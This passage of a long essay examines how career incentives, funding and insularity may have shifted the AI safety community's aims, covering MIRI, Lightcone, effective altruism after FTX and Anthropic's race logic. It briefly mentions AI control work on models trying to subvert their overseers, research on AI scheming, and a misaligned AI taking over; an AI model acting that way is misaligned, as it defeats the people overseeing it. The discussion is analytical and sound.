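Kulveit answered that most people can't keep this up. He said they come to believe that the rewarding job is harmless or even useful, rather than deciding to help kill everyone for money. He thought intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. He thought he knew perhaps tens of people who could resist sensibly. Others resist by letting the fear of doom overrule everything else they want, which he compared to avoiding sex for fear of hell. He considered this unhealthy and a bad state of mind for original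 research.

Wentworth agreed that this describes most people. He protects himself by habitually treating any pull towards mainstream status as a trap. He argued that people who follow that pull mostly learn to conform, and end up with less power than they expected. He thought that others could in principle learn this habit, but that most have to learn it from bad experience. One reader remarked that money does make everyday life much nicer.

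If Kulveit is right, drift caused by careers is hard to distinguish from an honest change of mind. A researcher may sincerely believe that a laboratory job will reduce the danger, and believe it because the laboratory offered him the job. His sincerity would then be weak evidence that he hadn't drifted. But Kulveit's claim is hard to test, and it also applies to pessimists, since people whose friends admire pessimism have a reason to adopt it. The best evidence would be what people believed before they had an offer, and how the beliefs of those who accepted changed compared with the beliefs of those who declined. Kulveit relied instead on his experience of people, and his own group's funding is mixed evidence for his claim. Another participant found public records of about $2 million in grants to the group, and Kulveit said that its funding had increased since 2026, though he didn't think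 this affected the argument.

Ngo hoped only that a small group could give credit for restraint and leave out anyone who found the sacrifice too great. He believed the early rationalists had shown that a small group can become influential quickly. Others thought this left the larger problem unsolved, because a big community needs institutions that make integrity sustainable. Restraint is also hard to reward, since anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet. One participant proposed publishing a coded fingerprint of the idea and revealing the idea itself once someone else had found it. Another had considered doing this with his own ideas but decided against it, because showing that an idea was good would take nearly as much work as using it.

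### Copying and recruiting

Another participant in the same discussion blamed too little ambition at the top. He thought AI safety had no leader, so junior people copied whoever had the highest status. His example was AI control, Redwood Research's work on using a model safely even if it is trying to subvert the people in charge. Redwood had taken it up for reasons that depended on its own position, and he thought many newcomers who copied it without understanding those reasons had partly wasted their time.

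He blamed short grants and training programmes that expect people to start building something around the third day. Participants might have done better to spend six weeks reading and two weeks proposing experiments that companies could run. He suspected that mentors would have agreed if asked. If so, the newcomers were responding to an expectation that hardly anybody held. This kind of copying differs from Wentworth's selection because it could draw people to a hard subject as easily as an easy one, if the right person worked on it.

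Recruitment can become an end in itself too. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post for people who want to build up the field, starts from the argument that someone who recruits two others like himself has doubled his impact, then points out that if everyone did this, nobody would do the research. A lawyer who replied to an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, thought people shaped their plans to suit funders who wanted a certain number of converts to full-time safety work. This would be a clear case of goal displacement, though one reader's experience doesn't show how common it is.

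### A test of shared values

Effective altruists often ask whether someone is "value-aligned", meaning roughly that the person agrees with the movement about what matters and how to decide what to do. The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer criticised this in a 2020 EA Forum essay, "Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists". She accepted that agreement makes it easier to work together. But she argued that a movement trying to influence the distant future gets little feedback from the world, so it depends on its members to notice mistakes, and people who think alike tend to overlook the same ones.

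Cremer described a community whose members had similar backgrounds, admired intelligence and deferred to a few leaders without checking that they deserved it. Members trusted that private documents the leaders shared with one another contained good reasons for the movement's priorities. They relied heavily on one another's writing and were becoming more dismissive of academic journals. Under these conditions, a newcomer who wants a job or a grant from the movement has a reason to adopt its opinions as well as its goals. Cremer argued from what she had seen as a member and had no survey to show how many people behaved this way.

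The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 illustrated her argument. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and a large donor. A court later convicted him of fraud. Ngo thinks it plausible that he was extremely value-aligned with the movement's stated principles. But he lacked the ordinary ethics that most effective altruists take for granted, and a test of agreement with the movement wouldn't have detected that.

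Testing for shared values does, however, help prevent a movement from being gradually taken over by newcomers who care about something else. But it also removes some of the people most likely to notice that the movement's plans have stopped serving those values. Cremer's worry is therefore more about people who keep the goal but can't tell that they are failing than about people who forget it.

### Life around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality

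In October 2021 Jessica Taylor described her time as a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She had published little about it before, largely because she was afraid. She decided to write after Zoe Curzi described her own experiences at Leverage Research, which was in the same circles and had experimented with psychological methods on its staff.

Taylor recalled that in 2017, before MIRI publicly announced its secrecy, researchers already weren't supposed to ask one another what they were working on. Colleagues told her that powerful AI was probably coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. She had a psychotic breakdown that autumn, and thought the atmosphere around MIRI and the Center had contributed to it.

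Readers at first responded warmly to Taylor's post. Then Scott Alexander commented that she had left out something important. He attributed her breakdown to a group around Michael Vassar, the former president of the Singularity Institute. The group regarded ordinary society and the two organisations as corrupt. In her reply, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor noted that her post had fallen from over 200 votes to 61 since Alexander's comment, which had reached 382. Yudkowsky and others considered the omission serious. Alexander later interviewed many of the people involved and withdrew his claim that Vassar had made people psychotic. Judging by the votes, readers quickly stopped believing an uncomfortable account when a respected member questioned it, which was a little like what Taylor had feared.

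Former colleagues disagreed about the atmosphere. Soares believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. Someone who had spent six years at the Center and then at MIRI said that his own experience was very different, but that this didn't make hers false, because the two organisations weren't uniform. In an anonymous account of the Center, staff spent most of their time together and came to look down on outsiders as "normies". A former staff member replied that this didn't match his experience at all, and that his friendships outside the community had grown stronger while he worked there.

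Several readers wanted the community to say plainly that Leverage had been worse. Anna Salamon was more interested in patterns that many organisations might share, and was relieved that Taylor had made it possible to discuss them. These accounts can't show how common the distress was or what caused it, because they come from people who chose to speak, years later, in an argument about their friends and former employers.

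Taylor described people who took the mission so seriously that an ordinary conversation about AI could seem dangerous. This is evidence against the version of the drift story in which people came for pleasant puzzles or a good salary, since they would have had little reason to put up with that. Identity may still have distorted people's judgement, because someone who believes that a few dozen colleagues stand between humanity and extinction will find it painful to admit that their research is failing. Soares and Yudkowsky did admit it in 2020, so at least for them this pressure wasn't overwhelming.

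The most extreme case is the small group that newspapers call the Zizians, after a blogger known as Ziz who had moved in rationalist circles in the Bay Area. Ziz and her followers came to see MIRI and the Center as corrupt, and in 2019 police arrested four of them during a protest at a northern California retreat where the Center was holding an event. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that investigators had linked the group to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont, including that of a US Border Patrol agent. Prosecutors charged several people associated with the group. The case shows how badly apocalyptic moral reasoning can go wrong in isolated people, but the group was tiny and hostile to the community's main institutions, so it is not evidence of how ordinary researchers choose their projects.

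### Outsiders study the field

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University made one of the few academic studies of the field's culture, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They began in 2022 by looking at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. They analysed online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions to learn how the community sustains itself.

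They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and decides on a career reducing the risks from AI. She ends up building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers in her spare time on the forums that drew her in.

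On *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that recruits came mostly from computing, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and read the same few books. She said the community had also built its own funding bodies, non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, describes the team's second project as a study of emerging work practices in alignment. The team asked researchers what they do all day and how they know that they are making progress.

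The study is more systematic than the forum testimony because Ahmed's team chose what to examine and looked at several kinds of material. But it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their work to gain standing. Most sciences have training schemes, prizes and standard textbooks, so without a comparison it is hard to say what is peculiar to this field. The team also started with a wealthy donor's grants, which made it likely to find the best-connected part of the field.

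Ahmed is openly critical of the community. She considers its fears speculative and called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the editors of the special issue that carried the paper argue that a few industrialists' power, wealth and ideology limit what can be published in mainstream computer science. These opinions don't invalidate what Ahmed's team observed, and the team's main finding fits poorly with the idea of drift. If moral conviction and technical claims are as tightly joined as they say, the community still has its mission.

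Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which draws on interviews with people inside and outside the field, looks more closely at jobs and friendships. It appeared soon after Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is the kind of tie the article raises concerns about, though the article does not flatter the funder.

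Transformer's example of these ties is METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI systems. METR grew out of an organisation that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. He later became head of safety at a US government centre for AI standards, and he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers had worked at leading AI companies. Most of Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for his own team, said that he had to vet strangers, so it was much easier to hire someone he already knew. Hiring acquaintances is a sensible way to save time, but it gives newcomers a strong reason to become known to the people who hire.

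Some of the field's fashions may have spread in the same way. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the enthusiasm for tracing the mechanisms inside neural networks was misguided and attributed it to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Academic specialists in language complained that newcomers kept rediscovering known methods. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, had joked with a co-author that academics joined in anyway because students needed advisers, funders needed people to give grants to, and there was free pizza. But in the week the article came out, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this work, so at least one large employer could cut back on a fashionable subject.

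The most direct evidence that careers influence research comes from a former OpenAI employee who spoke anonymously. He said policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than scientific merit. This affected which projects people would take on, he said, because nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not let them publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. If they are right, a researcher at the company could keep his original aim and still learn to avoid the questions most relevant to it.

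People outside the companies had fewer such restrictions, but many of them avoided academic journals too. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers why, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. A better reason is that peer review is slow, while Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Another is that overworked reviewers increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT.

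The drawback is that fewer outsiders look for mistakes. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the work of researchers in the 1970s who claimed to have taught apes language. The paper warns that a close group of worried researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers did. It treats the danger as serious and calls for more rigorous experiments for that reason.

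People in an insular field don't necessarily agree with each other. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and finds the field more divided than outsiders may suppose. The interviewer asked the experts for their own views and told them not to defer to anyone else. This is a good way to find out what people think, but it may exaggerate how independently they act, since they may still defer to others when choosing projects or awarding grants.

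The field's separation from neighboring research is easier to measure. Researchers mapped more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that authors mostly worked with others in their own camp, with few connections between the two. AI ethics deals with harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests, and many people in both camps want to prevent AI from doing harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any research with this aim is AI safety research, and find that people in the field often don't talk that way. Group loyalty may explain some of this, but people who believe that AI could kill everyone also have an honest reason to treat extinction as a separate subject. Collaboration data can't distinguish between these explanations.

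## 2022 to 2026: from technical plans to public argument

On 1 April 2022, sixteen months after MIRI admitted that its main research programme had largely failed, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that the institute's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". A colleague soon explained that the title was an April Fool's joke but the pessimism was real. Yudkowsky expected somebody to build a superintelligence before anyone learned how to align it, and expected it to kill everyone. Within two years MIRI had prioritised public argument over technical research. People who had come mainly for the mathematics would have had good reason to resist that change.

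### A scale for very bad odds

Yudkowsky worried that people who thought survival very unlikely would stop trying, because doubling a tiny chance still leaves a tiny chance. He suggested that they aim for "dignity", which he measured by the logarithm of the odds:

dignity = log₂(chance of survival ÷ chance of extinction)

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one point of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 therefore adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, though the second saves roughly 170 times as many expected lives. The scale may help morale, but it also lets people feel useful when they have barely changed the chance of survival.

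Yudkowsky was more worried about another kind of self-deception, in which people argue that everyone will die unless their scheme works, so they may as well assume it will. He thought people who do this once keep doing it whenever they meet an unpleasant fact. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has less than a 1 per cent chance of happening. He also ruled out lying to keep people calm, because good people who lie can no longer coordinate with anyone.

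Yudkowsky didn't regret MIRI's research. He asked whether its staff should instead have chosen "easy irrelevant fake problems that we could make an illusion of progress on", and he thought someone had to make a serious attempt in case the real problem turned out to be easy. Someone who had simply enjoyed the puzzles could say the same, but would have no reason to match his effort to the odds, as Yudkowsky said he did. He wrote that he had worked hardest when he put humanity's chances at around 50 per cent, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard.

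Not all of Yudkowsky's colleagues were as gloomy as he was. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of disaster at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. One reply to Yudkowsky, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted his odds for the sake of argument but argued that his framing was demotivating. (In card games, an out is a card that would still win you the hand.) In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he could at least imagine people avoiding disaster without the care that Yudkowsky thought necessary, starting with AI systems that were roughly as capable as humans and still safe. He granted that many people would find this wishful.

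### Why so few people had proposed slowing down

If nobody could make advanced AI safe in time, an obvious alternative was to stop people from building it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who leads the research group AI Impacts, asked why the people around her had hardly considered this. In her account, some people spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, then gave up. When others suggested preventing the dangerous AI instead, the same people said it was unrealistic to get so many humans to cooperate.

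She had collected their reasons. Some said that slowing down in America would let less careful countries win, that criticism would mostly discourage the most careful companies, or that regulators wouldn't understand the technology. Some thought faster progress was safer, usually because of the overhang argument that researchers at AI companies also used. Others said that working on capabilities taught them things they needed for alignment, or that safety-minded staff could improve a company's decisions.

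Grace also suspected motives that people were less keen to defend. Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing may not want to wait, because he could die during a delay that hardly matters to future generations. Asking people to stop their work also feels hostile, particularly when they are friends, and many people who worried about AI had friends who were building it. And she thought people found it hard to feel they shouldn't take part in a project as deep and interesting as working out how to create minds from mathematics.

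That last motive is drift by interest, and Grace's essay is some of the best evidence for it. She compared how people treated two plans of similar difficulty and found that they met obstacles to technical work with enthusiasm and obstacles to slowing AI down with indifference. But she was describing conversations in her own part of a large community, and she said other people might have had different ones. The idea of delaying AI was already known, as Wei Dai had been suggesting ways to do it since the early years.

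She answered the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology by listing cases in which people had. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone clones humans, even though no treaty against it binds every country. Sometimes neglect is enough to hold a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

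She also questioned whether AI was an arms race at all. In her simple model, two countries each have goods worth 10 points and can pay 1 point to build a weapon. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has. Now suppose the weapon is a powerful AI, and that if anyone builds it, there is a probability p that both countries lose everything. A country can then expect to gain or lose:

if it builds alone: 9 − 20p

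if both build: −1 − 10p

if only the other builds: −10

if neither builds: 0

When p is zero, building is better whatever the other country does, as in an ordinary arms race. When p is 50 per cent, a country that builds alone expects to lose 1 point, so it should hold back if its rival does. But if the rival builds, it expects to lose 6 points by building too and 10 by holding back. With these figures, a country should always build if p is below 45 per cent and never build if p is above 90 per cent. In between, it should match its rival, which makes it worth trying to persuade the rival to stop.

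Grace didn't claim that her numbers were realistic. Extinction is far worse than losing ten times the price of a weapon, and a greater loss would make racing unwise even at lower values of p. The model is most useful for showing that people who disagree about the danger are in effect playing different games. A company that puts p at 5 per cent will race even if its competitor puts p at 60 per cent and has good reasons to stop.

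One reviewer later judged that many people, the reviewer included, had changed their strategy around the time the essay appeared. Another reader recalled that when they asked Yudkowsky in July 2021 whether people could make dangerous AI research embarrassing, he replied that human psychology didn't work that way.

### MIRI turns to governments

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called on AI companies to pause the training of stronger systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but didn't sign. He explained in TIME that he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the biggest computing clusters, track every advanced chip and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a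 rogue data centre by air strike, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate.

Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons and had spelled out the risk because laws ultimately rely on force and their supporters should admit it. He called the plan a horrible last resort and didn't expect governments to adopt it. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to provide other options because of this doubt, not because he disliked the plan.

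People outside the field had given him a little hope. Friends told him that when ordinary people first heard that AI might cause extinction, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in two decades.

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The institute wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the priorities changed because its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

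Of the two reasons, growing hope in governments explains the timing better. Despair about the technical problem went back years. Soares had reportedly put the chance of programming adequate safeguards at only 5 per cent in 2014, though he was more optimistic for a while after that. The public reaction was new. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI's researchers also thought there was little time left. In an autumn 2023 poll, their median estimate was that general AI would arrive in nine years.

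Bourgon still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted humanity to find ways of making people smarter first, and to leave alignment to those people.

The announcement includes a dissent by a staff member named Lisa. She accepted a short push for regulation but thought MIRI was better at research than at most other things. In her view, government advisers and company executives lacked rigorous technical arguments, such as ways to measure whether a system was safe. She thought public appeals based on philosophy wouldn't supply them.

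A reader also thought MIRI was giving up on theory too early. By the reader's count, perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic concepts. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to a mistaken idea of absolute rest, before Einstein quickly solved the problem. MIRI's failure might likewise be due more to its concepts than to the problem itself. Another reader feared that if MIRI told everyone alignment was nearly impossible and companies then seemed to make progress, nobody would listen to its other warnings. A colleague of Bourgon's answered that the difficulty of alignment was central to MIRI's case for government action, so playing it down would be dishonest.

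MIRI followed this with a plan for public work whose stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI. MIRI (2024) argued that nothing less would prevent disaster. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public whose title states its thesis. During a fundraiser later that year, a staff member admitted that MIRI's past work gave outsiders little basis for judging its next projects, but suggested that it could point to the book as evidence that it could succeed at something new (MIRI, 2025).

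After failing, MIRI kept its aim and changed its method. An organisation looking for a reason to exist might do the same, but the March of Dimes, arguably an example, chose a new disease after it had succeeded against polio. MIRI was not about to run out of money either. At the end of 2024, it reported just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024), and it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019.

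How much MIRI's leaders gave up is harder to assess. They had lost faith in their main research programme by 2020, so they no longer expected the work they dropped in 2024 to succeed. Writing for the public also brought them much more attention than agent foundations ever had. For Yudkowsky, it was a return to what he had done best, since his essays had drawn more people to the cause than his mathematics. The move away from research is strong evidence against the idea that MIRI cared about technical work for its own sake, but it can't show that its leaders disliked the change.

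### The pause movement

Other people turned to public protest. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, holds demonstrations outside AI companies and campaigns for a treaty to stop the training of more powerful systems. Holly Elmore, who had worked at the effective altruist research group Rethink Priorities, runs its American counterpart. Many campaigners share the technical researchers' fears and read the same blogs, which has made disagreements between the two groups rather personal.

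The campaigners complain that the money and respect in AI safety go to people who study models or work for the companies that build them. Those who ask the companies to stop have relied much more on individual donors. The campaigners say researchers avoid supporting a pause because they would lose friends, jobs and access to models. Grace had earlier encountered the same reluctance, expressed more politely, when safety people described slowing AI as "defecting" against their colleagues in capabilities research. She objected that the word makes one side sound treacherous for asking for what it wants, and thought that if anyone deserved the term, it was the people building machines that could plausibly destroy the world.

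Some researchers have serious arguments against a pause. Nora Belrose, who studies neural networks, argued in a 2023 debate on the EA Forum that a pause would probably backfire, because researchers need capable models to test their methods, and because a pause could push development towards less careful countries and let cheap computing power accumulate. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, also thought that slowing down could make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over, because of this accumulated computing power.

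The reviewer who thought Grace's essay had been so influential worried instead about the arguments that were winning support for slowing AI. These were about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, and the reviewer thought they would justify stopping a great deal of useful technology. An alliance based on them might be worthwhile, but its members would be tempted to adopt each other's beliefs. That is a real problem for a community that prides itself on accurate reasoning, and Grace's supporters can't dismiss it as the self-interest of people with laboratory jobs.

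The dispute about funding is hard to settle because neither side can show what its work achieves. But a researcher can at least publish a result, while a protest may change nothing or may persuade a minister to take the next meeting. Donors who want visible results will therefore tend to favour research, even if they don't care about prestige. Theorists without such results have made much the same complaint as the campaigners. The reader who raised the case of the ether thought policy work and established research programmes were both drawing support away from people with original ideas.

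### Landau-Taylor's warning

In "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers" (2025), the writer Ben Landau-Taylor argued that the turn to politics repeated an old mistake on a larger scale. In his account, people who feared AI had inspired software entrepreneurs to found OpenAI and its rivals by telling them AI would be supremely powerful, and were now telling governments the same thing. He expected the American government to develop AI for the military, as he believed it had done with every important technology of the past hundred years.

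Landau-Taylor also thought that nobody except Yudkowsky, who at least proposed waiting for more intelligent humans, had explained how going slower would lead to wiser decisions. Landau-Taylor wasn't persuaded that AI would cause extinction, so he had less reason than most to accept a risky plan as the least bad option.

His history has some support. Shane Legg first heard about human-level AI from Yudkowsky, and OpenAI's early backers included people who feared the technology. The prediction is less secure, because an official who believes that a machine will kill its owner would not want it as a weapon. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that nobody could truly own such a machine and that governments and armies must not be exempt. But an audience may accept that AI is powerful and ignore the risk of losing control of it, as some entrepreneurs had, and Landau-Taylor's warning applies to those people.

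A LessWrong reader answered that most people who talked about buying time wanted it for technical research, where knowledge accumulates regardless of what happens to institutions. This is a good reply only if the research is making progress. A member of the team at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, doubted that it was. He thought ten years of agent foundations hadn't produced close to a tenth of what was needed, and that a roughly hundredfold increase in the number of people working on alignment had mostly led to work that avoided the hard problems. He put his chance of success at perhaps 25 per cent if he had a hundred years and control over how the field grew.

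Others in the discussion were more hopeful. One listed progress in understanding how neural networks learn and in theories of how minds form concepts. He estimated that total spending to date on AI safety and governance was less than the annual budget of the European physics laboratory CERN, which he put at about €1.2 billion. He would have been pleased with the field's progress if it had a century left, but he didn't think it did. Another said that humanity had not yet made even a half-serious attempt. All of them, including those who thought the technical work was failing, judged it by whether it would prevent extinction.

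### Lightcone closes its offices

By then the Lightcone team had already acted on its doubts by deciding to close its Berkeley office. It had opened the office in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, with free food and more than 100 regular users. Three organisations, including Grace's AI Impacts, had their main office there. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. In January 2023 Lightcone told its guests that the office would close in March, and it later published the internal messages that explained why.

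Oliver Habryka wrote that the office had been valuable only if the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and he no longer believed it was. The community had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought it had probably brought powerful AI closer. He found much alignment research suspiciously hard to distinguish from capabilities research, and suspected that researchers liked to give their work both labels because this won them respect from both sides. He thought many of them were mainly trying to make alignment look respectable.

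He included himself in the criticism. He had given in to pressure to keep out interesting but socially awkward people, and now thought this was probably a terrible mistake. He also admitted he might be inventing sophisticated reasons for disliking a community that had become more professional and less like the one he had joined. He was still unsure whether his work had done harm, but thought it likely enough that he couldn't justify continuing.

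His colleague Ben Pace thought many of the newcomers had come for an interesting, well-paid job among nice nerds, not because they cared deeply about doing right. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about some research or trying to find out what the community rewarded, because they asked the same questions in either case. Another person had joined the office to look for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities he wanted to find, the person said he didn't know much about Yudkowsky, but a colleague used the phrase a lot.

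These are the impressions of two disappointed hosts, and Pace also gave practical reasons for closing. Running two sites took up staff time, and he wanted to try ways of helping people other than giving them desks. The team had also recently lost the FTX Future Fund, which had supplied part of its money in 2022. But Habryka had written his long list of doubts in October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed, so he didn't invent them to justify a budget cut.

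Before the office closed, Pace talked to the three organisations' leaders and 13 other people. He came away more hopeful because he learned of benefits he hadn't known about. The team then put its effort into Lighthaven, a run-down Berkeley hotel it had bought and was turning into a conference venue. When a reader asked what had changed, a member of the team said Lightcone now charged for most things, which made people less inclined to flatter it, and gave permanent space to only 10 to 20 people. The team had regretted its choice of guests, but it still believed in bringing people together.

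Michels would not have expected an organisation with staff and a following to close a popular office because it might be doing harm. The closure suggests that some of the people who had done most for the community still cared whether it was serving its purpose. But their reasons for closing the office were a long list of complaints about drift by career and by reversal.

### Effective altruism after FTX

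Habryka thought the FTX fraud was an unusually large example of something common, since he had often seen effective altruists justify aggressive or misleading conduct by its expected benefits. In an argument about the movement's leaders, he added that people seek prestige mostly because it seems useful to their cause, not because they enjoy it. If he was right, drift by career can begin with a sincere plan to gain influence for the mission, and asking people about their intentions won't reveal the drift.

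The movement lost money and much of its trust, and some of its organisations became reluctant to use its name, but its commitment to AI grew. In March 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of general AI go well. It thought companies could plausibly build such AI by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks. It kept its older advice on other causes online but put no new effort into promoting those causes. Some effective altruists worried that students interested in poverty or farm animals would no longer find a way into the movement.

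By this time, critics were accusing effective altruism of two nearly opposite faults. People who had joined because of malaria and factory farming said the movement had abandoned its first causes for a speculative one. Campaigners for a pause, and scholars who studied the movement's donors, said it focused too much on technical research and too little on politics and society. Both groups can point to real decisions. But only about a third of the movement's funding in 2022 went to the long-term future and existential risk, so by that measure it hadn't left its first causes, though its conferences and career advice may have shifted.

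The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, proposed a way forward in "Effective altruism in the age of AGI" (2025). He thought some people expected effective altruism to fade as AI safety became a separate field, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He also thought fear of bad publicity since FTX had made the movement timid, and many readers agreed that it had lost some of its intellectual character.

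MacAskill wanted effective altruists to help society through the transition to general AI. They would continue their work on poverty, animals and AI safety, and also take up neglected questions such as whether AI systems can suffer, what character they should have, how to stop a small group from using them to seize power, and who should govern space. He argued that an extra person working on these neglected questions would generally do more good than one working on technical safety research or related policy.

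A movement that valued technical work for its own sake would hardly welcome this advice. The advice also follows effective altruists' original method of looking for important problems that few people are working on. But several of MacAskill's new causes are the sort of questions philosophers enjoy, and he was already working on them. They also offer even less feedback than alignment research, because nobody yet knows how to test whether a model suffers, whereas researchers can test whether it obeys an instruction.

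## 2021 to 2026: the attempt to make AI safe from inside a leading company

People who feared AI have gone furthest in building it themselves at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and said they would put safety first. Five years later, its Claude models compete with OpenAI's for first place. Much of the argument about drift now depends on how one judges this company.

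Anthropic's founders had close ties to effective altruism, beginning with Dario Amodei's to Open Philanthropy and to Holden Karnofsky, who later married Amodei's sister Daniela. Early investors included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. Tallinn has since said that Anthropic could have raised the same money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and that he thought the founders wanted to keep venture capitalists' profit motive from shaping their early strategy. He considered it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to investors who shared their concerns helped them recruit. If so, the community lent Anthropic credibility, as Ben Hoffman suspected it had done for OpenAI in 2017.

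The founders have tended to play these ties down. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. She may never have counted herself a member. But Anthropic belongs in this history because of what its founders said they were trying to do and who backed them.

### The argument for building it yourself

Anthropic's founding argument starts from the premise that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, even if some developers abstain. Researchers can study many of the dangers only in the most capable models, and the companies that build those models control access to them. Building them costs billions, so a safety-minded company has to sell products. Such a company can also show its rivals that safety measures are affordable, and governments are more likely to listen to it. Anthropic calls the effect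 it hopes to have on rivals a "race to the top".

The same reasoning explains why Anthropic doesn't stop developing AI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Some invented figures show what this depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company builds the decisive AI and 30 per cent if a careless one does. With no careful company in the race, the risk is 30 per cent. If a careful company joins and has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the risk falls:

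0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

But perhaps the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds 10 points to both figures:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%

The careful company has then made things slightly worse, even though its staff are sincere and it takes more care than its rivals.

Ngo thinks Anthropic ignores many harms of this kind. In *What just happened?*, he points out that Amodei's push to scale up models at OpenAI did a lot to create the problem that Anthropic now says it is racing to solve. He credits the company with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, and with Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks. One of his readers expected many people to start from the opposite view, that Anthropic has done more good alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have been in its place, and is likely to support a pause. Nobody can measure how much Anthropic has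 sped up its rivals, but we can check its willingness to stop against its record.

### An unwritten intention

According to one critic, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, employees and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and would release only second-best models. In 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the frontier. The critic found no clear acknowledgement that the policy had changed.

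Ngo accepts that Amodei intended Anthropic not to advance capabilities. It is hard to establish how firm that intention was, because it seems to have existed mainly in private conversations. Investors may have heard what they hoped to hear without being promised anything. Ngo complains that Amodei never discussed the intention publicly, since doing so would have allowed employees and outsiders to respond when the company started to advance capabilities.

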